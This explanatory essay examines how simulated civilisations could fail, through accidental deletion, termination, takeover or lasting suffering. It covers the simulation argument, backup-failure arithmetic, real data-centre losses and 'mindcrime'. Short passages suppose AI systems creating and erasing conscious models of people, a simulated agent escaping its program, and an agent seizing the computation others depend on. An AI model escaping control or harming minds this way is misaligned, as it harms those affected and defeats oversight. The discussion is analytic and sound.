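# How simulated civilisations could fail, and how the likelihood of each failure is judged

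## What is a simulated civilisation, and what counts as its failure?

A simulated civilisation is a society whose members' minds run as software on a machine that also computes the world they live in. As far as we know, nobody has built one. The idea matters in philosophy and in the study of catastrophic risk because people may some day build or move into such a society, and because our own world may already be one. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we already live in a simulation.

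A simulated civilisation can be destroyed by anything that destroys an ordinary one, including war. It also depends constantly on computers that its members may not own or see, and whoever controls those computers can stop, alter or erase it. Most failures discussed in the literature result from that dependence.

### A world to build and a world to wake up in

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad sketches several ways people might come to build a simulated society. In one, software copies of human brains arrive in 2090 and do any mental work that people can, but faster and more cheaply. They live mostly in virtual surroundings because robot bodies cost more and carry more risk. In another, pollution and engineered diseases make the Earth's surface so dangerous that people copy themselves into virtual worlds. The biological population falls to zero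 over a few centuries, while its digital successors occasionally take robot form to maintain the machines. Saad uses the phrase "large-scale social simulation" only for systems that model at least tens of thousands of minds and their interactions. He holds that simple ones are already feasible, and thinks it somewhat more likely than not that ones with conscious inhabitants will become feasible within a century if technical progress continues.

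When people build a society, we can ask what its designers chose, including how many copies of each mind they keep, who may switch the machine off, and whether the inhabitants can repair it. Somebody knows what was chosen and could change it.

If our own world is the simulation, we can only guess at its designers' choices from our own behaviour. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, examines whether the beings who run our world might end it. He concedes that their motives and programming habits are hard to predict, and he extrapolates from what human researchers now want from simulations and how human programmers now deal with a misbehaving program. This is weak evidence, but it is somewhat stronger for ancestor simulations, which simulate the simulators' own history or variations on it, because their makers would be the descendants of people much like the inhabitants.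 Even then, as Greene grants, the descendants may want very different things.

### Terms

A simulated mind is any mind that runs as software, whether copied from a brain or written from scratch. A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a simulated mind made by scanning a particular brain and computing what that brain would do.

Neuroscientists use "emulation" in a stricter sense than the everyday one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, will most likely invent a plausible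 answer. An emulation of the diarist would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

The host is the set of physical computers that a simulated civilisation runs on. The simulator is the person, institution or machine that runs the simulation and can change or stop it. In Saad's story of the abandoned Earth, the inhabitants do much of the simulator's work themselves.

Simulated people might build simulations of their own, which are called nested simulations. The reality that nobody simulates is the basement level. Harris, in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, numbers the levels above it: simulated beings at level 1 create simulations at level 2, whose inhabitants may create level 3, and so on. Greene adds that every computation at every level ultimately runs on basement hardware. A fire in the basement computer room would therefore end all the simulations at once, whereas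 the inhabitants of level 1 can shut down level 2 and survive.

### How far brain emulation has come

No one has emulated a human brain or anything near it. Zanichelli and colleagues, who count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to single synapses measured about one cubic millimetre, and no one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once in any animal. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a model of a fly's brain in a simulated body (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). Neuroscientists objected, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A team at the University of Washington had trained a network with a worm's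 wiring to walk a fly's body, so walking is little evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the model was not a full copy. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) provided better evidence that October, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons of a fly's brain and nerve cord without any training, and the simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. When they shuffled which neurons connect to which, but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, it reached only 18%. A good part of the behaviour therefore evidently depends on the specific wiring. However, only seven of the 15 nerve pathways that they tested separately met every criterion, and some of the failures were due to features missing from wiring maps, such as electrical synapses. According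 to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a first human brain emulation is likely within decades rather than years.

### Does a mind need a brain?

Nearly everything written about the death of simulated people assumes substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on the pattern of computation and not on the material that carries it out, so silicon running the right program would have experiences just as a brain does. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept this view in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* and conclude that a sufficiently faithful brain emulation would be conscious. They also hold that uploading can count as survival for the person who uploads, much as waking from a coma does.

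Greene reports that most philosophers of mind accept the thesis. Greene also argues that simulated people who act as real people would must be running computations close to those of a human mind, so we should expect them to be conscious. This argument will persuade only those who already believe that computation is what matters for consciousness.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests, in a view he calls speculative, that felt experience may rest on the electrical oscillations in living neurons, with ions crossing real membranes. A computer could represent those oscillations without having any. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that a running computer does contain real dynamics, since its parts interact in real patterns, and that these can reproduce the structure of the oscillations at some level of abstraction. The two disagree about which level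 matters. Chalmers supports a fairly high one with a thought experiment in which someone gradually replaces a brain's neurons while the larger pattern of activity stays the same. If the biological material were essential, the person's experience would fade while they went on talking as if nothing had happened, which he finds hard to believe. Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone could make the replacement without changing the behaviour. Chalmers still regards the biological view as a serious possibility, and no experiment has settled the question.

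If substrate independence is false, erasing a simulated society would kill nobody, and no one inside it could suffer. Saad notes that risks of catastrophic suffering do not arise in simulations without consciousness, although such simulations can still affect the world outside. We also could not be pure software, because we are conscious. At most, we could be biological brains connected to a virtual world. Chalmers thinks the statistical argument supports this version of the simulation hypothesis less well, because pure simulations are probably easier to make in large numbers.

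To map a brain at the level of synapses, technicians now preserve the tissue after death and cut it into slices, which destroys the brain. If a society uploaded itself this way and the copies were not conscious, the catastrophe would happen on the day of the move, because no one conscious would be left. The copies would behave like the people they replaced, so they would report that everything had gone well.

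### The simulation argument

The modern case that we may be simulated comes from Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* It starts from substrate independence and the computing power that a technically mature civilisation could command. Greene quotes an estimate, presented as conservative, that one computer of that era could run all of human history a million times a second. If anyone ran such simulations on any significant scale, simulated people would soon outnumber unsimulated people.

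The arithmetic is simple. Let *f* be the share of civilisations that reach the needed technology, and let *N* be the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. Suppose that a civilisation has on average *H* people in its history before that stage, and that each ancestor simulation contains the same number. For every *H* people with an unsimulated life there are then *f·N·H* people with a simulated one. The simulated share of them all is *f·N·H* / (*f·N·H* + *H*), and because *H* cancels, this comes to

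*f·N* / (*f·N* + 1).

If *f* = 1% and *N* = 1,000, then *f·N* is 10 and the share is 10/11, or about 91%. In that case, most people with lives like ours are simulated even though 99 in 100 civilisations fail before they reach the technology. With *f* unchanged and *N* = 10, the share drops to about 9%. The share is half when *f·N* equals 1. *N* is an average over all the civilisations that could run simulations, including those that run none. If only one in a thousand of them runs any, but it runs a million, *N* is still 1,000.

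For the share to stay small, *f·N* has to be small, and there are two ways for that to happen. This yields Bostrom's three alternatives, of which at least one must be true:

- almost no civilisation reaches the stage at which it could run ancestor simulations, for instance because almost all of them go extinct first;
- almost none of those that reach it run any such simulations, perhaps because they find them dull or immoral;
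- almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The argument leaves open which of these three propositions is true. Greene reports that Bostrom recommended spreading one's confidence over the three, which gives roughly a one in three chance that we are simulated. Chalmers prefers a longer list of obstacles, which he calls "sim blockers", and concludes that we are probably simulated unless at least one of them holds. He also shows how hard it is to reduce the probability to zero. Someone who sees only a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and a 10% chance that anyone would make many of them, is left with a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, if the two questions are independent.

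In the arithmetic, *H* cancels only if simulations are as populous as the histories they copy, an assumption that deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A thousand simulations, each with a thousandth of the people, count for no more than one full simulation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has raised the possibility that we live in a very small simulation, perhaps one city with false screens at its edge and fake news from outside. Chalmers replies that such a city would be difficult to keep small. A New Yorker who comes home from San Francisco has detailed memories of the place, and the obvious source of those memories is a detailed model of San Francisco with people in it. This reply is strong for an age of air travel and video calls, but weaker for an isolated population in an earlier century, as Chalmers allows, or for a simulation that lasts only a few moments.

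### From a share to a degree of belief

If the third alternative is true and 91% of people with experiences like ours are simulated, then Bostrom thinks each of us should be 91% confident of being simulated. He relies on the indifference principle. Under this principle, a person who knows that a fraction *x* of such people are simulated, and has no other evidence about which sort they are, should have confidence *x* in being simulated. Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, treats the principle as a separate "further step" and writes it as Cr(SIM | *f*<sub>sim</sub> = *x*) = *x*.

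The main objection is that no reading of the principle is both true and strong enough to support the conclusion. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson considers five readings and argues that two are false, two are too weak to yield the conclusion, and the last yields it only with an extra hypothesis that nobody has reason to believe. Part of the dispute is about what evidence is. Externalists hold that a person's evidence depends partly on their actual surroundings and not just on how things seem to them. Someone who sees a real tree may then have evidence that a simulated person lacks, even though the two could never tell their situations apart from the inside. In that case, counting how many people are simulated does not settle what either should believe. Bostrom (2005) replied to Weatherson on this and other points in *The simulation argument*, and philosophers still disagree about this one.

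*Against Self-Location* (2024) challenges one argument for the indifference principle. The argument starts from the case where no simulated mind has experiences like ours, so we could be certain that we were not simulated. It seems to follow that if only a tiny share of the minds with such experiences were simulated, we should be almost certain, and the same reasoning is then extended step by step to every share in between. The paper disputes the first step. Our certainty in the extreme case may rest on an impersonal fact, that having experiences like ours is incompatible with being a simulation. Once a few simulations do have such experiences, this is no longer true, and we need not remain almost certain. The objection removes one reason for the principle but does not show that the principle is false.

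The dispute over the indifference principle affects how likely we are to be in a simulated civilisation, but it has limited bearing on the study of how such civilisations fail. Someone who rejects the principle outright can still believe that a great many simulated civilisations will exist, and can worry about every way they might end.

### Pausing, deleting and restoring

Unlike a biological society, whose members die when it stops functioning, a simulated civilisation can stop in several ways, only some of which are disasters.

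Pausing a simulation means halting the computation while the host keeps a complete record of its state. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so at zero speed no time passes for anyone inside. If the simulator resumes a thousand years later, the inhabitants notice no gap between one thought and the next.

To delete a simulation is to destroy that record and every copy of it. After this there is nothing to resume.

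To restore a simulation is to start it again from an earlier saved record. The inhabitants lose everything that happened after the save. If a society runs a thousand times faster than its host's clock and saves its state once a day by that clock, a crash just before the next save erases nearly a thousand days of the society's own time, or about 2.7 years. Children born in that interval do not come back. Whether the older inhabitants have survived, or have died and left near-duplicates behind, is a question about personal identity. Bostrom and Shulman lean towards survival in the closely related case where a mind moves from one computer to another, but a reader who thinks each run is a separate person will count a death for every restoration.

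An interruption is a failure only if it is permanent, because a pause that ends does not harm those inside. If nobody ever restarts the simulation, the pause is as bad for them as deletion, even if the record remains intact. A paused society cannot restart itself, so it depends on somebody outside who remembers what the record is and still has a machine that can run it.

### Four kinds of failure

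A simulated civilisation fails when it ends for good or when its condition becomes terrible and stays that way. Most of the failures discussed in the literature fall into four kinds.

Accidental deletion is the permanent loss of simulated minds that nobody intended to destroy, or that nobody recognised as minds. If a technician deliberately wipes a set of servers, thinking they hold an abandoned game, the loss of any minds on them still counts as accidental.

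Termination is the ending of a simulation by its simulator's decision or by a rule the simulator set in advance. An automatic memory limit that shuts the program down while no one is watching therefore counts as termination. Bostrom meant termination when he included the shutdown of a simulation in a 2002 list of existential risks.

Takeover happens when a program, an owner or a coalition gains power over the computation that all the other simulated minds depend on. Bostrom and Shulman point out that this might tempt an attacker more than conquest does today. Massacring a human population ruins the economy it runs, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and keep what it produces.

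The remaining kind of failure is survival in a terrible state. The machines run, the backups work and the population may even grow, but the lives are so bad that it would have been better to stop. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could imprison digital minds, mistreat them or copy them against their will, all invisibly within one computer. Measures that protect a society from deletion don't help against this failure and may do harm, because they keep the victims running.

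A single civilisation can suffer several of these kinds of failure in turn. For example, a coalition could take control, keep the population in misery for a long time, and finally erase it to free the hardware. Anyone estimating the probability of each kind of failure has to decide which of these events to count, or they will count the same civilisation three times.

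## How could simulated minds be deleted by accident?

A crash that leaves an intact record of a simulated society only pauses it. An accident kills the inhabitants only if it destroys the running minds and every saved record that someone could still restart. Several ordinary faults could do this.

### From a fault to a permanent loss

Simulated minds could be lost when disks wear out or when buildings flood or burn. The loss is permanent only if no other copy existed or if the other copies were close enough to be destroyed too.

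In *Business models for the simulation hypothesis*, Katsamakas (2023) points out that all software has bugs, and that a bug or a hardware defect could end a simulated universe, including ours if we live in one. A bug would delete the inhabitants permanently only if it also damaged their saved records. For example, a bug could slowly write wrong values into the inhabitants' memories while everything seemed to work. Each nightly save would then store the damaged version, and the host would overwrite its oldest saves to make room. The last good save could be gone by the time people started forgetting their parents' names.

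A faulty update can spread much faster, because operators like to keep all their machines on the same version. If the update changes the format in which the host stores minds, it may also convert the backups and ruin them all in the same way. GitLab's *Incident Review* describes a milder case. One incorrect change by Google Cloud put systems across its global infrastructure into a crash loop, in which a program repeatedly starts and fails. Most services were back about 20 minutes after Google confirmed the cause. No data was lost, but the distance between the sites gave no protection against the outage.

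A mistaken command could delete simulated minds even if the software has no bugs. For example, a technician who means to clear a test copy might type the name of the live one. Storage software that keeps several copies synchronised would then delete all of them, as it was designed to do.

A resource limit that the simulator sets as a stopping rule counts as termination, but a limit can also delete minds by accident. For example, the population could grow until the disks are full. The society would keep running in working memory, but every new save would fail, and the warnings would go to a mailbox that nobody reads. If a short power cut cleared the memory months later, any saves still on the disks would be months old.

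The operator may also run out of money. Katsamakas argues that the greatest risk for a simulator is that the project or its business model fails. He is concerned with the simulator's losses, but the inhabitants would lose more. When the operator stops paying for electricity, the society only pauses. It is deleted when a liquidator sells the machines and the buyer wipes the disks, perhaps without knowing that they held minds. Neglect has the same result more slowly, for instance when the last engineer who understands the storage format retires. Keeping many copies far apart gives little protection if a single owner pays for them all.

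### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose that an operator keeps *n* copies of a society in separate places and replaces any that fails. Let *p* be the probability that a given copy fails in a given month, before anyone can replace it. If the failures are independent of one another, the probability of losing all the copies in the same month is

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 3, this is one in a million. The figures here and below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for a society of minds.

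The formula holds only if one copy's failure makes another's no more likely. A common-cause failure, which is a single fault that destroys several supposedly independent copies at once, breaks that assumption. Let *b* be the share of failures that strike every copy together. The probability of total loss is then

*b·p* + [(1 − *b*)·*p*]<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 1% and *b* is 5%, the first term is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and with three copies the second term is less than one in a million. The total is about 500 times what it would be if all failures were independent, even though 95% of failures affect only one copy. The table gives the monthly probability of losing everything for the same value of *p*.

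| Copies | No shared failures | 0.1% shared | 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

When 5% of failures are shared, a fourth and fifth copy add almost no protection. Cutting that proportion to 0.1% makes three copies about 45 times safer. Faster repair doesn't help with shared failures either, because they leave nothing to copy from. It does help with independent failures. If the operator replaces a lost copy in three days instead of a month, the other two have a tenth as long in which to fail, and the monthly risk from independent failures drops about a hundredfold. Over a century, a monthly risk of one in a million adds up to about 0.12%, and a monthly risk of one in 2,000 adds up to about 45%.

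*b* is close to zero for broken disks in distant buildings, and close to one for a deletion command that every copy obeys or an update that every copy installs. Three copies can therefore make loss from worn-out machines very unlikely while leaving the risk from bugs and commands about the same as with one copy. An operator who already has three distant sites should spend money on giving them different software and different people in charge before paying for a fourth.

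How often inhabitants face such accidents also depends on the simulation's speed. If a society runs a thousand times faster than its host's clock, a century of disk failures and fires is spread over 100,000 years of its own history, so these accidents become rare in any one lifetime. Faulty updates and mistaken commands may not become rarer, because if the inhabitants maintain their own host, they will make changes and mistakes at their own pace. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that if wars and revolutions came at their historical intervals but on digital timescales, an ordinary human lifespan would include an implausible number of them.

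### Error correction and distance

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the best case that accidents can be made extremely rare. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they ask whether an institution could keep its goals for millions of years. One of their proposals is to store those goals as whole minds, so their points about storage apply directly to simulated minds. They claim only that such preservation is feasible, not that anyone will bother to do it.

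Accidental deletions begin with small errors, such as a single bit that flips from 0 to 1. The simplest remedy is to store each bit several times and use the majority value. If each stored bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and the majority of five about 0.001%. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies. Flipped bits need a majority vote because they look just like correct ones. After a fire, one good copy is enough because it is clear which copies burned.

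Some codes are better than plain repetition. By the noisy-channel theorem, anyone storing a long enough message can make the chance of error as small as they like while multiplying the storage by only a modest constant. Running a mind takes more care than storing one, because errors could build up from one step to the next. Finnveden and colleagues describe a method, going back to John von Neumann, that breaks the computation into parts, runs each part on several machines, and feeds the most common output into the next part. The number of machines per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it.

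The paper acknowledges that protections against small hardware errors would not help if a meteor hit the computer. It accepts that small errors can fairly be assumed to be independent but larger disturbances cannot, so it proposes storing copies far apart. An operator who keeps copies all over the Earth, and eventually in space, can replace each one that an earthquake or a fire destroys. All the copies would be lost only if the destruction happened everywhere at about the same time. The paper concludes that only global catastrophes or "intelligent action" could destroy such a store.

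This argument is convincing for physical accidents but much weaker for software faults, because error correction only ensures that a machine carries out the program it was given. Finnveden and colleagues grant that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". They are worried about AI systems whose goals shift as they learn, but a flawed software update poses the same kind of problem. All the machines run the flawed program correctly and get the same wrong answer, so a majority vote among them doesn't detect the error.

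Similarly, storing copies far apart protects them from a single earthquake, but one administrator could still delete them all. Whether "intelligent action" covers such a deletion depends on how broadly one reads the phrase. In their summary, Finnveden and colleagues write "intentional action" instead, which would exclude an employee who deletes everything by accident. They also argue that large failures tend to be noticeable, so somebody can repair the damage in time. Both points can be checked against real data losses.

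### A fire and a blank field

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out in Daejeon at the National Information Resources Service, which runs the South Korean government's computers. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that, according to state auditors, the contractor hired to replace some batteries had passed the job to another company, which passed it to two unlicensed firms that did not switch off the power to the battery rack. The auditors also found that an official had turned away fire inspectors five months before the fire because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire the centre asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. Restoring full service took 95 days.

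A simulated society with intact records would have been paused for those 95 days. But the G-Drive, a Daejeon system where 125,000 officials kept their working files online, lost about 858 terabytes. A ministry official said it was "large-capacity, low-performance" storage and, unlike other systems, had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. The ministry believed that final reports had survived, because officials also file those in a separate approval system. In the closest equivalent for a simulated society, its laws and published books would survive, but the people who wrote them would be lost.

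Many other systems had backups, but 237 of 690 backup facilities were in the same server room as the originals, and some systems lost both, according to *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (김, 2026), a Korean news report on the same audit. Only 54 of 709 systems had disaster recovery (standby equipment ready to take over), and staff used it for seven. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 systems the fire destroyed had it.

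The Daejeon fire is consistent with Finnveden and colleagues' claim about what is feasible, since a copy in another city would have saved the G-Drive. But it is evidence against assuming that a capable operator will do what is feasible, because a rich and technically advanced state left its officials' files in one room on the grounds that they were bulky and cheap. Simulated minds would be bulky too. If a backup is in the same room as its original, *b* is close to one for fire, however many copies are kept there.

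Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports that the government now plans to copy 121 of the Daejeon systems to another centre in real time by the middle of 2027. This would protect the data well against a fire, but a real-time copy repeats a mistaken deletion within moments, so someone must also keep older saves to recover from one.

Simulated minds could be deleted by a mistake in setting up the computers they run on. In May 2024, Google's software accidentally deleted a private cloud rented by UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google's staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool filled in a default that nobody knew about, a fixed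 term of one year with automatic deletion at the end. The software sent no warning when the year was up, because it sent warnings only for deletions that a customer had requested.

In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) wrote that the fund kept duplicate systems in two geographies and lost both copies in the deletion. Google later wrote that they were in two zones of a single region, which would be closer together. The distance made no difference in this accident because one subscription controlled both copies.

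Separate backups allowed the service to be restored after several days of round-the-clock work. According to Google, backups in its own storage service survived in the same region and were instrumental in the recovery, together with third-party backup software. The claim in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) that the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google without a third party's backup is therefore probably too strong. In both accounts, the useful backups were those that the deletion order did not cover.

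Google accidentally deleted a pension fund's computers, and there was no worldwide catastrophe. If Finnveden and colleagues' exception is for intentional action, it is therefore too narrow. "Intelligent action" could be read to include a clerk who skips a field, but then it would also include most of what goes wrong in a well-run data centre, and the claim that only intelligent action could destroy the store would be much less reassuring. The mistake also went unnoticed for a year. Unlike a fire, a wrong setting can stay hidden until it takes effect, and by then every copy may have it.

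Control systems can also spread the effects of physical damage. Google Cloud (2023) reported that after a water leak in one of its European data centres in April 2023, some pages and operations of its management console were unavailable worldwide until engineers removed the affected region from the console's list. In May 2026, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, Google blocked the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, which took Railway offline. As far as these accounts go, neither outage destroyed any data, but they show that a customer can lose access to many machines at once while most or all of them still work.

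None of these cases gives a value for *p* or *b*. They were reported because something went badly wrong, and nobody publishes a count of the backups that worked. Google says it had never had an incident like UniSuper's, and if so, the yearly risk to any one customer must be small. An operator responsible for people might also take far more care than one responsible for office files. But the cases do show that common causes have defeated duplication in practice, through things as ordinary as a shared room or a shared account.

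To guard against accidental deletion, someone independent of the operator should keep a copy on different software, where the operator's commands can't reach it. But each extra custodian is another place from which someone might steal the minds and mistreat them, and Bostrom and Shulman note that stealing a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. Waiting a while before updating a copy also helps, because faults in the update may show up elsewhere first, though the copy becomes out of date if nobody updates it.

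### What a month-old backup brings back

Suppose a simulated society loses every recent record and is restored from a save made a month ago. If it runs at the speed of ordinary life, most people lose a month of memories. Some lose a marriage or a reconciliation. Babies born during that month are gone, and people who died during it are alive again.

If the society runs a thousand times faster than its host, restoring a 30-day-old backup erases about 82 years of its history, though the operator might accurately report that the backup worked and only 30 days of data were missing. Everyone born in those years is gone, which in a population with human lifespans means nearly everyone. A 100-year-old comes back as an 18-year-old with no memory of their spouse, career or children.

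Whether a restoration counts as survival depends partly on how much time passed between the save and the crash. If someone loses a month, it is easy to accept that they survived, since a bad concussion can cause a similar loss of memory. If a centenarian loses 82 years, the claim looks strained, because so little is left of the person who existed just before the crash. Either way, the lost years still took place, and the pleasures and griefs people felt in them were real. A restoration cannot bring back the memories, works and people that came after the save.

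Restoring only part of a society would also leave people with mismatched memories. If two people met three weeks ago and only one has to be restored from a month-old save, that one will not recognise the other. The operator could avoid this by resetting everyone to the same date, but that would erase a month from people whom the accident had spared. Finnveden and colleagues warn that frequently resetting human minds to earlier versions would raise severe ethical problems. They are discussing deliberate resets by a controlling institution. An operator restoring people after an accident would have a much better motive, but the effect on the person reset would be the same.

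### Is it less bad if a near-identical copy survives?

Sometimes a deleted mind leaves behind a copy that was running at the same time and differs from it by an hour or a week. One view is that little is lost in such cases. If a person can survive a move from one computer to another, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, it seems unimportant whether the second computer started just after or just before the first stopped. The surviving copy has the same memories, loves the same people and can finish the same work. The only loss is whatever the two did not share, so if they differed by an hour, the deletion is about as serious as an hour's amnesia.

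On the opposing view, deleting a copy is a loss because that copy would have gone on having experiences. The surviving copy's experiences are not a substitute, any more than one identical twin's long life makes up for the other's early death. Bostrom and Shulman supply a premise for this view too, since they hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one. Suppose that ten copies of a woman each have 50 good years ahead, and an accident deletes nine. On the first view she has survived, but the accident has still prevented 450 years of experience.

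The two positions are compatible, because the first concerns whether the person still exists and the second concerns how much experience there will be. Someone who cares only about the total amount of experience could make up for the loss by using the freed machines to run nine more copies of the survivor, or nine strangers. Someone who thinks that each running copy is a separate subject with its own claim to go on living will say that this replaces the victims without saving them.

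The first view weakens quickly as copies diverge. Two copies that separated ten years ago have different friends and perhaps different politics, and neither would accept deletion just because the other survived. In a society that runs a thousand times faster than its host, those ten years pass in under four days of host time. Copies therefore stay near-identical only briefly, unless the operator forces them to stay synchronised.

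A stored backup is not running, so it has no experiences to lose. Deleting one while the original is running harms no one at that moment and only removes a protection. An operator can therefore add stored copies without adding possible victims, which is not true of running copies. Error correction by repeated computation is harder to classify. If three machines carry out every step of a mind and compare results, it is unclear whether there are three streams of experience or one. Bostrom and Shulman state their doubling principle for independent runs, and machines that constantly correct one another are not fully independent, so the principle does not settle the matter. If there are three streams, an engineer who switches off two of the machines to save power has ended two-thirds of the experience in that society, and none of the inhabitants could tell.

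## Could minds be created and deleted without anyone recognising them as minds?

Backups protect only the minds that somebody knows about. Some writers argue that a program's intermediate calculations, which nobody backs up, could one day contain people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that a program predicting human behaviour will build models of people, and that a sufficiently detailed model of a person may also be a person. The program discards the model once it has its answer.

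Bostrom later called this kind of harm mindcrime, meaning moral harm caused by a computer's internal processing alone, whatever its effect on the outside world. The term covers minds that suffer while they run as well as minds that the program erases. Such an erasure is an accidental deletion, because whoever runs the program doesn't know it contains a mind.

### From prediction to person

In *Mindcrime*, Yudkowsky uses aeroplanes to explain how a model of a person could become a person. A very rough model of an aeroplane includes only its approximate shape, mass and engine power. Engineers need a model that tracks the air flowing over the wings. The more accurate the predictions have to be, the more the computation resembles a detailed simulation of the aeroplane in flight. Likewise, the program that best predicts a man named Fred may go through steps much like Fred's own thoughts. It may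 try out thousands or millions of versions of Fred, some of them unhappy, and drop those that don't match what he does next. If these hypotheses are people, they "die when they are disproven", as Yudkowsky put it in 2008.

A program might model a person even when its task isn't about psychology. In Yudkowsky's example, a program reading the directions on a toaster oven models the writer to work out what they mean. He also describes how minds might arise in a program that isn't modelling humans. The most efficient way to allocate a computer's memory might be a conscious program, and an AI system considering changes to its own design might run and end conscious models of its possible successors.

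Whole simulated societies could be created and deleted in the same way, without anyone intending to make them. An AI system might try to work out how intelligent life arises on other planets, or whether it is itself running inside an alien simulation. To do so, it might model alien societies in enough detail that their members were conscious, and stop each model once it was no longer informative.

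### A hundred million villagers

Suppose a planning program has to choose an evacuation plan for a village of 100 people on a flood plain. It generates a million candidate plans. For each plan it simulates the day of the flood with a detailed model of every resident, records how many escape, and clears its memory for the next plan. The number of models it creates and deletes is

1,000,000 plans × 100 people = 100,000,000.

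If each model is a person, advising one village has ended more lives than there are people in Germany. The real villagers may all survive the flood and be grateful for the plan.

The 100 million modelled villagers live for one day each, for a total of about 274,000 years of experience, or about 3,400 lives of 80 years. The harm is closer to 3,400 deaths if we count experience and closer to 100 million if we count separate subjects. The same question of what to count arises when an accident deletes near-identical copies.

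The total depends heavily on the program's design. If a crude model of crowds on roads first eliminated all but the best 1,000 plans, the detailed stage would create only 100,000 minds. The designers might do this to save money, but they would have no moral reason to unless they suspected that the models were people.

The villagers are all models of one design, so the uncertainty about whether they are conscious applies to all of them together. Either all 100 million are people or none are. If there is a 1% chance that they are people, the expected number of deaths is a million, but the actual number would be either zero or 100 million.

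A program could run more than one model per living human, and Yudkowsky thinks that mindcrime could exceed all human tragedy to date. He still would not call it an astronomical disaster, because humanity's long-term future would remain. By contrast, according to the encyclopedia entry *Malignant AI failure mode*, Bostrom lists mindcrime among the ways that a project to build superintelligence could end in an existential catastrophe. Both could be right about different cases, since a single data centre full of discarded models would leave our future intact, but a system that used most of the resources within our reach on them would not.

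### Does accurate prediction need so much detail?

People predict one another all the time with coarse models. An insurer can forecast how many of 100,000 customers will die next year without representing any of their thoughts. The flood planner might need only walking speeds, the width of the bridge and the share of people who ignore sirens. Yudkowsky grants that an advanced system would usually avoid brute-force simulation. It could use a probability distribution, such as a 70% chance that a resident goes back for the dog, without representing any exact human.

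Yudkowsky replies that such a model may still contain a person, because the program could abstract some parts of a mind and compute the rest in enough detail for consciousness. He asks anyone who is sure that abstraction prevents this, "how the hell do you know that?"

That is a fair reply to someone who claims certainty, but it doesn't show that useful predictions need much detail. The best possible prediction of a person may well require something close to a simulation, but few users need one that good, and detail takes computing time. The coarse-model objection therefore probably succeeds for evacuations, traffic and insurance, but it is weaker where the answer depends on one person's private reasoning. *Computation Hazards*, a 2012 summary of discussions on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who asks a prediction program what a particular engineer will do if offered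 a contract. The easiest way to find out may be to simulate the engineer's mind, and the simulation ends when the program answers.

That summary defines a computation hazard as a large harm that may arise merely from vast amounts of computation. Mindcrime is its main example, but the term also covers dangers such as a simulated agent escaping from the program. One suggested source is a program that runs nearly every possible algorithm. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of scientific reasoning, tests all possible hypotheses against the data, and some of those hypotheses would describe people. A commenter objected that the work grows so fast with the size of the programs tested that no conceivable computer would get beyond tiny ones. The summary's author agreed that this case was unrealistic and mostly of philosophical interest. The risk remains for programs that search specifically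 for good models of people.

### Would a detailed model be conscious?

Someone can accept that a brain emulation would be conscious and still deny that a predictive model of a person would be. The model only has to predict the person's behaviour and, like the language model trained on a diary, may do so through very different processes from the person's own. If it does, its accuracy gives us little reason to think it has the person's experiences.

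Bostrom and Shulman make a similar distinction for digital actors. They would allow a contented digital actor to play a character in pain, as human actors do, but not if its "method acting" produced an inner model of the character that itself suffered. An audience could not tell the two cases apart by watching the performance, so someone would have to examine how the actor produced it.

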